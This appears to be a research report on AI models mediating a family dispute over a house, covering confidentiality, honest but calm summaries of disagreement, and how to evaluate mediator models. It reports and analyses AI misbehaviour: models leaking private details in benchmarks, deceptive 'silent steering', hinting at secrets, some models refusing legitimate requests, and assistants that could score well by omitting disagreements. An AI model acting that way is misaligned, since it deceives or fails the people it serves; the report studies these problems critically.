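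Bergen and Kraus then told the system to affirm less and to ask, for example, what would happen if a flatmate saw things completely differently. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Bergen and Kraus don't report whether these students also became more flexible, and nobody in either experiment went on to negotiate. The system could prepare every party to a dispute at once, but they have so far tested it with only one party. If it privately affirmed Ana, Ben and Carla in turn, they could all arrive better prepared but with their positions further apart.

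### Ben's debt

An assistant can also learn a secret in a private conversation. Ben's debt is the reason a loan from his sisters might work, but they don't know about it. A human mediator who learned of the debt in a private meeting with him would need his consent to tell them.

Thirteen of the 21 mediators interviewed for *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) used private meetings. One said that parties can talk there without having to save face or admit something in front of a person they don't trust. Another uses them to ask blunt questions such as "Could you actually pay this?" An assistant could likewise ask Ben in private whether a loan would solve his problem before anyone raises it in the family chat.

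An assistant can keep a secret without deceiving anyone, because deceiving someone means deliberately leading them to believe something false.

| What the assistant does | Does it betray Ben? | Does it deceive his sisters? |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses: "Ben is in debt, so a loan might suit him." | Yes | No |
| Hints: "I wonder if one of you is short of money." | Yes, in effect | Yes, because it pretends to be guessing |
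| Asks Ben: "May I tell them you need cash by spring?" | No | No, if what it then tells them is true |
| Steers towards a loan without saying why | Not in words, but they may guess | Yes, if it presents the loan as an idea with no private reason behind it |

Telling the sisters what Ben said would be honest and might lead to the best settlement. But he spoke in confidence, and if the assistant breaks that confidence, none of the siblings will tell it anything useful again.

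Ben's sisters, Ana and Carla, will probably work out that the hint refers to him, because only he is pressing for an immediate sale. The hint also misleads them, because "I wonder" implies that the assistant doesn't know, when it does.

Silent steering, as in the British divorce mediation, would let Ana and Carla think they were choosing freely among the options when the assistant had chosen for them, for reasons they couldn't examine. It is the most tempting of the four because it could produce a good result without any visible breach.

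Mentioning a loan isn't always deceptive, though. The assistant can check whether it would have made the same suggestion without knowing the secret. It could ask all three siblings when they need money and what for, then list every arrangement that fits their answers, including a sale, a delay and a loan. Asking them would also give Ben a chance to speak for himself.

Suppose Carla then asks, "Has Ben told you something?" The assistant can't honestly say no. It can reply that it never discusses what anyone tells it privately, but this protects Ben only if it gives the same reply when there is no secret. Otherwise, Carla could infer from the reply that Ben has told it something. The siblings should therefore hear the rule before any of them confides in the assistant.

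The assistant's best course is to ask Ben for consent to share all or part of what he said in private. He might let the assistant tell his sisters about the debt, or only that he needs cash by spring, or only that he would consider a loan. The assistant should show him the exact sentence before posting it. If he refuses, it should drop the subject, even if the family ends up with a worse settlement.

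Consent to a vaguer sentence isn't enough if the sisters might lend Ben money, because the debt matters to any lender. If Ana and Carla agreed to a loan believing that his finances were sound, they would be taking a risk that the assistant knew about and they didn't. The assistant could put the loan on the list without mentioning the debt, but it couldn't honestly recommend the loan as safe. Before the sisters commit, Ben has to tell them about the debt or the assistant has to stop helping with the loan. The assistant should warn him of this when it first suggests the idea.

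Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out that an AI agent in a mediation must put someone's values first, whether the mediator's, the parties', the host institution's or the paying client's, and that any choice will let someone down. Here the assistant keeps what Ben told it private even if that delays a settlement, but it won't mislead his sisters to help him get the loan he wants.

### Whether models can keep a secret and still use it

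All this assumes the assistant can act on what Ben needs without mentioning why he needs it. Muses-Bench showed that models may leak secrets or refuse legitimate requests, but other tests are closer to Ben's case.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested models as one employee's assistant in 562 invented workplace group chats, giving them private notes about that employee. A good answer uses the practical point and leaves out the reason, for example by declining extra work on the employee's behalf without mentioning a chronic illness. With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 revealed something private in 49% of the chats and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%. The strictest privacy instructions brought both rates down to about 9%, but the share of GPT-5.5's answers that used the notes fell from 82% to 66%.

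The models leaked more in group conversations. In a comparison where they knew which information the employee didn't want to share, GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14% of one-to-one conversations and 27% of group ones. The stronger models often leaked information even though, when asked separately, they could correctly say who was in the chat and what was suitable to share.

In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as assistants shared by a whole team, in 265 invented scenarios. When one assistant had access to everybody's information, GPT-6 Astra's notes for its decision included 19% of the details it should have left out, and Claude Fable 5.1's included more than 40%, despite strict privacy instructions. Because these leaks were into working notes, not all of them would have reached another person. Gupta and colleagues counted a detail as leaked if it appeared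 in any of three attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never passed on personal details unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it passed on 36% of the private details attached to something relevant, such as the medical appointment that explains why an employee is busy at ten. Ben's debt is this kind of detail because it explains why he wants to sell now. The people in the tested scenarios had no conflicting goals, whereas Carla would have a reason to press the assistant for more.

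Leaks fell substantially when Gupta and colleagues gave the model a version of each relevant fact without the private detail and warned it about what was private. They call this an idealised remedy, because somebody has to decide beforehand what information the model may receive. In the siblings' case, Ben can decide. One copy of the assistant could talk to him privately and agree on a sentence such as "Ben needs some cash by spring". The copy in the family chat would receive only that sentence, so it couldn't reveal his debt or steer the conversation because of it. If Ben approved nothing, that copy would have no more information than his sisters do.

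## How to state a disagreement honestly without inflaming it

An assistant that knows what it may reveal still has to choose its words. "Ana doesn't want to sell" and "Ana is blocking the sale" report the same objection, but the second also blames her. Mediators have long had written rules relevant to such choices, and AI companies now publish rules for their models. Both sets of rules call for honesty and respect for people's own decisions, but these two aims can conflict when someone would rather not discuss the subject.

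### What mediators owe the parties

The best-known American rules are the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution revised in 2005. They are mostly guidance rather than law. The Idaho State Bar adopted them as aspirational guidelines for mediators in all fields in *The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005). Bruce Meyerson, a former Arizona judge, thinks people who sue their mediators may still rely on the standards.

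Meyerson compares the 1994 and 2005 wordings of the first standard, self-determination. In 1994 it meant the parties' ability to reach "a voluntary, uncoerced agreement". Since 2005 it has meant a voluntary decision in which each party makes free and informed choices about both the process and the outcome. Suppose Carla accepts a sale because she mistakenly believes her sister Ana has accepted it too. Her consent meets the 1994 wording because nobody forced her, but it falls short of the 2005 wording because it was uninformed.

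Under the Standards, a mediator should, where appropriate, tell the parties that it's important to consult other professionals, though she isn't expected to guarantee that every choice is informed. She must not undermine the parties' self-determination to raise her settlement rate. A developer who rewarded an assistant for every agreement would create the same incentive to put settlement ahead of the parties' own choices.

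A mediator must be impartial, meaning free from favouritism, bias and prejudice, and must withdraw if she can't be. She also may not accept gifts or favours that would raise doubts about her impartiality. An assistant that has spent an evening helping Ben with his arguments might do best to tell the siblings so and leave the summary to someone else. If Ben also pays for the subscription, his sisters could fairly ask whether that influences the assistant.

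The confidentiality standard covers indirect as well as direct disclosure, so a mediator couldn't even hint at Ben's debt without his consent. The Standards also forbid her to knowingly misrepresent a material fact. She can therefore give an incomplete account of why Ben wants to sell, but not a false one.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude, says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude shouldn't tell even the white lies that most people tell their relatives, or create a false impression through technically true statements, but it may choose what to emphasise and put things kindly.

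The constitution also discourages deliberate vagueness, though it allows Claude to openly decline to answer. In the siblings' chat, Claude could say "I'll leave the summing-up to the three of you", but it would be discouraged from answering Ben with "You all want what's best for your mother".

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it wants its models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values that are supposed to guide this judgment. Three of them matter most here:

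- Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.
- Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
- Care includes attention to the circumstances of everybody affected, which would bring in the siblings' mother although she isn't in the chat.

The model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a perspective. It shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks the person would like to hear. If Ben asks for the best case for selling, the model can make it, but it shouldn't treat his obvious impatience as a request.

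A new part of OpenAI's Model Spec deals with context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and keep private information out of messages to other people. In OpenAI's example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues.

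Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could later regret an angry email, but it must not treat a decision it predicts as one the user has already made. Likewise, the assistant can't record Ana as consenting just because she'll probably give in, or as refusing just because it suspects that she minds.

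Neither company offers much guidance for three users of equal standing. Anthropic lets the business that deploys Claude decide which users have authority over what. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave all end users the same level of authority, and at that level a later instruction overrides an earlier one that contradicts it. Mowshowitz found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Following the later instruction makes sense when one person changes her mind. But if Ana asked the assistant not to contact valuers and her brother Ben then asked it to go ahead, the assistant would follow Ben's instruction because he wrote last.

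Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they give little guidance in difficult cases. The pregnancy example fits his complaint, since hardly anyone would want that news in a work email. Ben's debt is harder because it could lead to a settlement that suits all three. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI says they don't fully do so yet.

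### The case for surfacing

Carla is about to look at care homes on the assumption that the family will sell the house. If the assistant has read Ana's objection and leaves it out of a summary, it has decided how much Carla may know about a decision that is partly hers. It can't justify this as respect for the siblings' wishes, because Carla never asked it to withhold objections from her.

If the assistant wrongly reports that Ana still objects, she can quickly correct it by writing that she now agrees. Wrongly reporting that she agrees is harder to undo, because she would have to contradict her brother as well as the assistant.

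Once somebody has asked where things stand, it is hard to call an assistant neutral if it leaves out the objection, because the omission helps Ben, who wants to move quickly.

Stating the disagreement may also be kinder than it looks. Ana will find out sooner or later that her brother and sister both want to sell. If she learns it now, she has time to look for somewhere to live or propose an alternative. If she learns it from the estate agent's photographer, the news will be just as bad and she'll also resent how she heard it.

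### The case for restraint

Self-determination can also be a reason for an assistant to hold back. The parties' choices about process include which subjects they raise, when, and in front of whom. Ana may be planning to ring Carla on Sunday and explain her objection privately. An assistant that lists the objection on Thursday evening takes that choice away from Ana. People who go to a mediator have at least agreed to mediation, whereas Ben only asked for a list of valuers.

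The assistant may also have misread the conflict. It sees the messages but not the conversation Ana and Ben had in the kitchen an hour ago, and it may not know that "fine" is how Ana says yes. The argument for surfacing a disagreement depends on such mistakes being easy to correct, but they aren't always. If Ana was still wavering, she would have to back down in front of her family to correct the assistant.

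An assistant also takes in more of a family chat than a relative, who misses many of the remarks and forgets most of the others. If it noticed and raised every inconsistency, it could cause disputes the family would not otherwise have had. Some of those would be about trivial or insoluble matters that couples and teams do well to leave alone.

*Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a more general reason for caution. It says that OpenAI wants to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own, because it values human autonomy. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't adopt the goal of making family members more honest with one another or of reconciling them, so the argument also counts against smoothing over their disagreements.

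An assistant has strong reasons not to raise a subject nobody has mentioned, but they don't justify writing a summary as if everyone agreed. People still disagree about what the assistant should do unasked when it can see that one sibling is about to act on a mistaken belief about another.

An assistant can often satisfy both sides by asking the whole group a question. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that an AI act as an adviser, not a decision-maker, and often ask clarifying questions before it gives advice. The proposal acknowledges that an AI that keeps raising considerations can become annoying or push an agenda, though it also reports that leading models raised too few. Before contacting valuers, the assistant could ask, "Should I tell them you're planning to sell, or that you only want to know what the house is worth?" The assistant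 needs the answer anyway, and asking gives Ana a chance to speak without revealing what she thinks.

### Threats and requests to keep the peace

Signs of abuse change how a disagreement should be stated. Under the Model Standards, a mediator who becomes aware of domestic abuse among the parties must take appropriate steps, which can include postponing or ending the mediation. An assistant will rarely know this so clearly. Suppose that in another family's chat a husband writes, "You know what happens when you embarrass me," and his wife then cancels a visit to her sister. An assistant could accurately list their positions as "she wants to go, and he would prefer her to stay", but that would present a possible threat as a difference of taste.

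Asking her in front of him whether she really agrees would be worse, because an honest answer might put her in danger. The assistant can stop helping the couple towards a settlement and keep its suspicion out of the shared chat. If she writes to it privately, it can tell her where to find specialist help and warn her that someone with access to her phone might read the conversation. The assistant may have misunderstood a private joke, but then the couple has lost only a summary.

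More often, someone asks to keep the peace. Carla might write, "Can we please not have another row about this?" She can ask that for herself, but she can't give up Ana's right to object or Ben's right to an answer. If all three agree not to discuss the house until Sunday, the assistant should drop the subject too. A brief reminder that they still have to decide about the sale would keep anyone from mistaking the delay for consent.

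Always following the latest instruction works badly here. If Ben asks for a summary an hour after everyone agreed to wait, that rule favours him. The assistant could reply that they had agreed to leave the subject until Sunday, and ask whether they all want to reopen it. Carla asked it not to start a row, and it can comply by saying nothing about the sale. It shouldn't try to satisfy both her and Ben by posting a summary that omits the quarrel, because her request doesn't entitle it to tell her that there is nothing to argue about.

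### Where neutrality becomes false balance

Neutrality means different things for values and for facts. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) defines a neutral answer on a political controversy as one that as many people as possible on each side would call a fair account of their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. He calls this "maximum equal approval". He doesn't think accuracy is enough, because people can deceive one another using only true facts.

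The siblings could apply this definition directly, since there are only three of them. For each sibling, the assistant drafts a sentence about how much that sibling thinks their mother's wish should count. Each then says whether their own sentence is fair. If Ana and Carla approve and Ben doesn't, the assistant rewrites Ben's.

Facts need more care. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ben writes that a care home costs £600 a week, but the homes nearby charge about £1,200. If the house would sell for £300,000, the money would last nearly ten years at Ben's figure but less than five at the real one. Ben might approve only of a summary that called the fees "disputed", but that would be false balance. He is entitled to a fair account of his view, but his approval can't settle what the homes charge.

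According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. In a family chat, the assistant should correct the claim without commenting on the person who made it: "The homes near you charge about £1,200 a week, not £600. At that price, £300,000 would last a little under five years." It should name its source so that Ben can check it. It needn't add that he was wrong or that Carla was right. It also shouldn't conclude that the family ought to sell later, because that doesn't follow from the fees.

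The assistant is being impartial when it corrects only Ben, because it applies the same standard to both people and only Ben has made an error. The correction may still look partial, since it helps Carla more than Ben. But if the assistant went looking for a mistake of Carla's to even things up, it would be treating the two differently.

Some facts really are uncertain, such as when their mother will need a care home. In these cases the assistant should give a range and say why it can't be more exact. Saying that "opinions differ" is less useful, because it makes a medical question sound like a matter of taste.

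An assistant can also create false balance when it responds to behaviour. If Ben insults his sister Ana and she asks him to stop, an assistant that replies "Let's all keep this respectful" treats her request as equivalent to his insult. It could instead write, "Ben, please leave out the remarks about Ana. What would you like to happen with the house?" This criticises only Ben, but it also invites him to continue the discussion.

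### Wording a disagreement step by step

The assistant should begin by attributing each position to the person who holds it. It should write "Ben wants the house on the market", because "The house should go on the market" sounds like the assistant's own advice. Attribution also forces the assistant to check whether anybody said the thing. If Ana's message agreed to the valuation, the assistant can report that, but "Ana is coming round to a sale" is a guess. Attribution can mislead when nobody disputes the point, though. "Ben says Ana lives there rent-free" suggests some doubt about a fact that all three accept.

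Next, the assistant should separate facts, interests and values. "You disagree about Ana's pay" is accurate but doesn't help the siblings make progress, because their dispute involves all three. If the assistant lists them separately, the siblings can look up the facts, bargain over the money and argue about the principle.

The third step is to use parallel phrasing for positions of the same kind. "Ben wants to sell, but Ana refuses" presents Ana as an obstacle, while "Ben wants to sell, and Ana wants to keep the house" gives each of them a wish. Reporting verbs should be parallel too, because a summary in which Ben "points out" and Ana "feels" presents his views as facts and hers as moods. Parallel phrasing suits interests and values, but using it for Ben's £600 and the real fees would create false balance again.

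The assistant then removes insults and keeps the content, which is harder than it sounds because an insult often contains a claim. If Ben calls Ana a freeloader, he is also claiming that she has already had her share by living in the house without paying. Deleting the insult without restating that claim would remove his main argument against paying her.

Finally, the assistant should invite correction without putting anyone on the spot. Asking "Ana, is that right?" pressures her to answer in front of her brother. The assistant can give her a choice by writing, "If I've misstated or left out anyone's view, tell me here or privately." When someone corrects the summary, the assistant should post a new one.

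### Ben's message in three versions

Suppose Ben writes this:

> "I'm sick of this. Ana's had six years of free rent and now she wants wages on top. Mum hasn't got a clue what day it is, so stop hiding behind what she wants. Every month we sit on that house costs me. Get it on the market or I'm getting a solicitor."

The message is hostile, but it is also informative. The table shows what each part contributes.

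| Ben's words | What they contain | A fair restatement |
|---|---|---|
| "six years of free rent" | A fact, if the dates are right | Ana has lived there rent-free for six years |
| "wages on top" | A view about fairness | Ben thinks she shouldn't be paid as well |
| "hasn't got a clue what day it is" | A claim about their mother's judgment, put cruelly | Ben thinks she can't judge what staying would involve |
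| "hiding behind what she wants" | An accusation about Ana's motives | Only if Ben wants it repeated |
| "costs me" | An interest | Ben says waiting costs him money |
| "or I'm getting a solicitor" | A warning | Ben says he will see a solicitor if the house isn't for sale |

An inflaming version might read:

> "Ben says Ana has lived off your mother for six years and is now using her illness to get paid. He's going to take her to court unless you sell."

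This is about as angry as the original and much less accurate. Ben didn't accuse Ana of using the illness to get money, and seeing a solicitor isn't the same as suing. The version also leaves out his reason for hurrying and his point about their mother's judgment, so Ana learns that her brother is furious but not what might satisfy him.

A smoothing version might read:

> "Ben is finding this hard and would love to see some progress. You've all done so much for your mother. Maybe it's time to talk about next steps?"

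Nobody would take offence at this message, but it leaves out every point Ben made. Ana doesn't learn that he objects to paying her, so she would be unprepared if a solicitor's letter arrived in a fortnight. Ben loses too, because he said something that mattered to him and got sympathy instead of an answer. "Next steps" also assumes that the family will sell.

An accurate version might read:

> "Ben wants the house on the market now, and says he'll see a solicitor if it isn't. He says waiting costs him money. He doesn't think Ana should be paid for her care, because she has lived there rent-free for six years. He also thinks your mother can't judge what staying would involve, so her wish shouldn't decide the matter. Ben, have I missed anything?"

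This version repeats only what Ben wrote in the shared chat. If the assistant had written "he needs the money", it would have used his private message about the debt.

The accurate version still leaves out almost all of Ben's anger, which a transformative mediator would say was part of his message. Ana may need to know how close he is to giving up on talking. The assistant could add "Ben is angry about how long this has taken", which he could hardly deny. The accurate version also omits his charge that Ana is hiding behind their mother's wish. The charge was an insult, but it was also his explanation of her behaviour, and she might want to answer it. The assistant could ask Ben whether he has anything to add, which would let him decide whether to make the charge again in better words.

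If Ben's sisters have already read his original message, a polite restatement can look like an attempt to excuse him. The assistant can do more if Ben shows it the message before posting it. It can ask whether he wants to send it as it is and offer the accurate version in the first person, much as OpenAI suggests for the angry email. Ben then decides what his sisters read and remains responsible for it.

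### What tests of AI rewording have found

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired Americans who disagreed about gun control and had them discuss it in an online chat. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested rewordings of one person's messages before that person sent them. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged that person's feelings or made the message more polite. The writer could accept a suggestion, edit it or send the original.

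People whose partners had this help rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to respect the other side's right to its opinion. Their views on gun control didn't change measurably. The rewording seems to have improved the tone without talking anyone out of a position, which is what the siblings would need. But the participants were strangers with no decision to make together, and it is easier to appreciate a polite message from a stranger than from Ben, who could sell your home.

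GPT-3 was already old in 2023, and researchers have since given models harder tasks. The Habermas Machine writes statements for a whole group, while other systems reply to the disputants in the AI's own voice. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) tested such replies on flame wars, which are long online exchanges that have turned into personal attacks. They collected 1,834 Reddit posts on subjects from parenting to football, had Gemini 2.5 rate how likely each was to contain a flame war, and ended up with 737 threads.

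Twelve models performed two tasks on these threads. For the judgment task, they identified unfair claims, emotional triggers and the points where the quarrel escalated. For the steering task, they wrote a message to calm the exchange and direct people back to what they disagreed about. For each thread, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 proposed principles for good mediation, GPT-4.1 merged them and three people checked the result. A language model then scored each answer against that thread's principles.

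Average scores ranged from 7.81 out of 10 for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to 8.41 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This narrow range suggests the test may not distinguish good mediation from passable mediation. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models were among the twelve tested, so they may have benefited from principles that they or closely related models had helped to write. All twelve models had their lowest steering scores on religion, perhaps because religious disputes are about values and leave a mediator little to clear up.

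To estimate the effect of the six open models' messages, the researchers inserted them into the threads and had a small language model write the users' replies. The score for toxic language varied widely with the mediator, from 25.4 with Qwen3-4B to 39.9 with Qwen2.5-7B. The score for argumentativeness, which weighs disagreement against politeness, stayed between 5.99 and 6.42. The researchers conclude that mediation made the exchanges less toxic but hardly less argumentative. But they give no scores for the threads without a mediator, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

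Compared with messages that people had written for an earlier collection of online conflicts, the models' messages were harder to read and much longer, and they contained fewer questions. People addressed the disputants as "you" more often, while the models tended to use neutral or collective wording. Some of these differences may arise because the people and the models were answering different threads.

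The models' preference has a drawback in a dispute. "You" can sound like an accusation, which may be why so few of the accusations in Garcia's mediation hearings used it. But "we all feel strongly about this house" avoids accusing anyone by leaving out who feels what. Using names avoids both problems, as in "Ben wants to sell now, and Ana wants to keep the house."

A steady level of argument isn't necessarily a failure either. If the siblings stopped insulting one another but kept disagreeing about the sale, the assistant would have done its job. The argumentativeness score can't show whether it did, because a thread in which people politely repeat themselves could get the same score as one in which Ana finally says she doesn't want to move.

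## How to measure honest and non-inflammatory conduct

A developer who wants an assistant to be honest without inflaming a dispute has to measure both qualities. Most tests of AI mediators measure agreement instead, and user satisfaction is easy for a company to measure. An assistant can raise both agreement and satisfaction by not mentioning disagreements.

### Two assistants with the same agreement score

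Suppose two assistants each help the siblings through an evening's discussion of the house. All the numbers are invented.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement score (out of 100) | 70 | 70 |
| Average satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Disagreements stated correctly | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Coverage of disagreements | 25% | 100% |

Assistant A states only the disagreement about paying Ana. The siblings settle on a small monthly sum and are pleased. Nobody has mentioned that Ana wants to keep the house, so a judge reading the chat finds little conflict about the sale. Assistant B states all four disagreements. The siblings have a less pleasant evening, but they settle on the same sum and agree not to ring an estate agent before the autumn. Both chats score 70, but only the siblings who used assistant B know what they still have to decide. After using assistant A, Carla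 might put down a deposit on a care home without knowing that Ana wants to keep the house.

Coverage of disagreements is the share of the parties' real disagreements that the assistant states correctly. A statement should count only if it gives each party's position, so "You have different views about timing" would not count.

The mediator Gary Friedman writes in *The trap of determining success by whether parties reached an agreement* that clients often ask about a mediator's "batting average". When a case could go either way, he says, mediators are tempted to press the parties into a deal and stop worrying about how good it is.

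Reaching agreement in a session is also a poor guide to what happens later. Pruitt and colleagues (*Long-Term Success in Mediation*, 1993) followed 73 cases at a community mediation centre in Buffalo, 63 of which ended in agreement. Four to eight months later, only about 60% of the parties said that the other side had kept to the agreement. How well a session had solved the immediate problem was unrelated to compliance, the later relationship or whether new problems arose. Joint problem-solving and a process that felt fair were better predictors of these outcomes.

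The small claims study by the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. People who reached an agreement were more satisfied that day and felt better understood, but agreement had no significant effect on any outcome measured later. The study's recommendations nevertheless say that people who agree are less likely to return to court, which its long-term analysis doesn't support.

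Satisfaction has a different weakness: people can be satisfied with very different treatment. *Mediation of Interpersonal Disputes* (Clarke, Valente and Mace, 1992) found high satisfaction with both mediation and going to court in North Carolina. In the charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues, people reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator was shifting the group's money.

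### Eight measures instead of one

The table lists eight things a developer could measure separately. An assistant could game each one in a different way, scoring well without behaving well.

| Measure | Data needed | Calculation | Way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of disagreements | A list of the real disagreements, and the assistant's messages | Real disagreements stated correctly ÷ all real disagreements | State every disagreement imaginable |
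| Invented disagreements | The same | Stated disagreements that aren't real ÷ all stated disagreements | State almost nothing |
| Recognition | Each party's rating of how well a summary gives their own view | The lowest rating in the group | Flatter each view, or quote everyone at length |
| Swap test | The same conversation with two parties' places exchanged | Pairs in which the assistant's judgment changes ÷ all pairs | Avoid making any judgment |
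| Later hostility | Matched conversations with and without the assistant | Insults and threats per 100 later messages with the assistant, minus the rate without it | Leave the disagreement out |
| Shift in outcome | Decisions by many groups with and without the assistant | Share choosing each option with the assistant, minus the share without it | Push different groups in opposite directions |
| Shares of speaking | The number of messages from each party | Variance in the number of messages | Prompt quiet people for one-word replies |
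| Lasting settlement | Private interviews and records months later | Disputes with a settlement that still works ÷ all disputes | Encourage settlements too vague to break |

Published studies have used measures similar to five of these. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, discussed below, measured recognition. Christian and Mazor swapped the parties in their written disputes, and Parisi and colleagues measured shifts in outcome and shares of speaking. Pruitt and colleagues and the Maryland researchers checked whether settlements lasted.

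The other three measures are proposals that combine existing methods. Those for coverage and invented disagreements check summaries of disputes fact by fact, as researchers already do with medical notes. The hostility measure combines the matched run without a mediator that Yun and colleagues used for consensus with the Maryland observers' practice of recording each time a party blamed, insulted or interrupted the other.

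Coverage and invented disagreements should be measured together, because an assistant can most easily get full coverage by stating every disagreement it can think of, and most easily avoid inventing any by stating none. If assistant B had also said that Ana and Carla disagreed about which care home to choose, when they did not, its coverage would still be 100%, but one in five of the disagreements it stated would be invented.

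The recognition score should be the lowest rating any participant gives, because an average can hide the person who was left out. If Ben and Carla give a summary 5 out of 5 and Ana gives it 2, the average is still 4. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 4,500 Americans each write down their own opinion on a public question and then rate how well an AI summary captured it. Writing first matters because someone who reads a fluent summary first may adopt its version of her view. But the AI had summarised other people's opinions, so a low rating could mean only that nobody in the summarised group had expressed the rater's view. Ana's rating would be easier to interpret because the summary covers a chat that includes her own words.

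The swap test, in which Ana asks for the summary instead of Ben, should include a second round where the person who asked objects to the answer. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models accepted a counterargument, right or wrong, more readily when a user raised it in a follow-up than when the models saw both answers side by side. The study used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in a family chat is unknown.

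If the siblings quarrel more with the assistant than without it, the cause may be the assistant's wording or just the news that Ana won't sell. To separate the two, the test for hostility needs a third run in which the siblings see the same disagreements as a plain list. Any hostility beyond what the plain list produces is due to the assistant's wording.

An assistant can shift outcomes without being at fault. If more families keep the house after an assistant has told them what care homes charge, they may have made a better decision. When the measure detects a shift, someone has to read the conversations to find out whether the assistant supplied a fact or kept repeating one option. The measure also requires many groups, because nobody can tell from one family's decision what that family would have decided without the assistant.

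Speaking share is the easiest measure to game. If Ben sends eight messages, Carla five and Ana two, the variance in message counts is 6. If the assistant then gets Ana to send four more messages that each say "ok", the variance falls to about 1.6, although nobody has learned anything about what she wants.

### Why a combined score would mislead

Companies like to rank models by one number. These invented scores show what the number would hide.

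| Assistant | Coverage | Calm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells everyone they nearly agree | 25 | 95 | 60 |
| States everything, rudely | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| States most things, fairly politely | 75 | 45 | 60 |

The average of the coverage and calm scores is the same for three assistants that would affect a family very differently. Training on this average would be worse than ranking by it. Each of the siblings' four disagreements counts for 25 points of coverage. If stating that Ana doesn't want to sell lowers the calm score by 30 points, omitting it raises the average by 2.5 points, so training would teach the assistant to omit it. The assistant would first learn to omit the disagreements that upset people most, which are often the ones they most need to know about.

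Changing the weights doesn't remove the need to decide how much calm to give up for a true statement. A developer could instead set a minimum for each measure. When asked for a summary, an assistant would have to state every disagreement the parties have voiced in the shared chat, and only assistants that did this would be compared on calm. Setting the minimums still involves a value judgment, but anyone can see it and object to it.

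A politeness score can't replace the other measures. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) collected 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were about as respectful as people and gave reasons for their views about as well. But their groups had only about a third of the range of views found in the human assemblies, a difference that a score for respectful discussion would not have shown.

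### Where the correct answer comes from

Coverage requires a list of what the parties really disagree about, and someone has to write it without relying on the assistant under test.

In a simulation, researchers can write the parties' positions first, as Yun and colleagues did, and compare them to see where they differ. For the siblings, a researcher would write down each one's position on the four points, then have simulated siblings or human actors hold the conversation.

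But a party may never say what is on her private sheet. If Ana's sheet lists "keep the house" and she types only "fine", an assistant that announces her objection is guessing, even if it guesses correctly. The researcher needs one list of all the disagreements and another of those that somebody has voiced in the shared chat, and should measure coverage against the voiced ones. The full list is for checking whether the assistant's questions gave Ana an opening to say more. Ben's debt should be on neither list, or the test would reward an assistant for revealing it.

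With real parties, an interviewer can ask each person confidentially before the conversation what they want on each point, what they could accept and what they would be willing for the others to hear. Two people who haven't seen the assistant's messages then independently list the parties' disagreements and reconcile their lists. Each party checks the description of their own position but doesn't see anyone else's. Because people change their minds, the interviewer should ask again after the conversation. The interviews may make people think harder about what they want, so every family in a study should have them, including those without an assistant.

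Research on medical notes suggests that it is risky to use a professional mediator's summary of the chat as the correct answer, although doing so would be quicker. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinicians' notes on consultations against the transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 such differences per note in the two collections they used. Their standard was strict, since a good note can leave things out. But a mediator's summary can leave things out too, and an assistant that correctly included them would lose marks.

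Models can help draw up the list, but they often disagree about which claims conflict. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI feedback on proposed American regulations, used GPT-4o-mini to label pairs of claims. When it labeled two claims as opposing, four other models agreed only 18% to 33% of the time and mostly labeled the claims as related instead. A person should therefore confirm each item before it counts for or against an assistant.

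The items also differ in importance, and missing the dispute about the sale is worse than missing the one about its timing. Fox and colleagues found that two models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more often than chance. Two models working from written rules agreed much better. A developer who gives some disagreements more weight than others should write the rules for doing so before anyone sees the results.

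### What model judges miss

Having people read thousands of conversations is expensive, so developers usually have a language model score them. But assistants smooth over conflict largely by leaving things out, and language models are bad at noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models texts with parts removed and found that they did poorly at identifying what was missing, especially when little had been removed.

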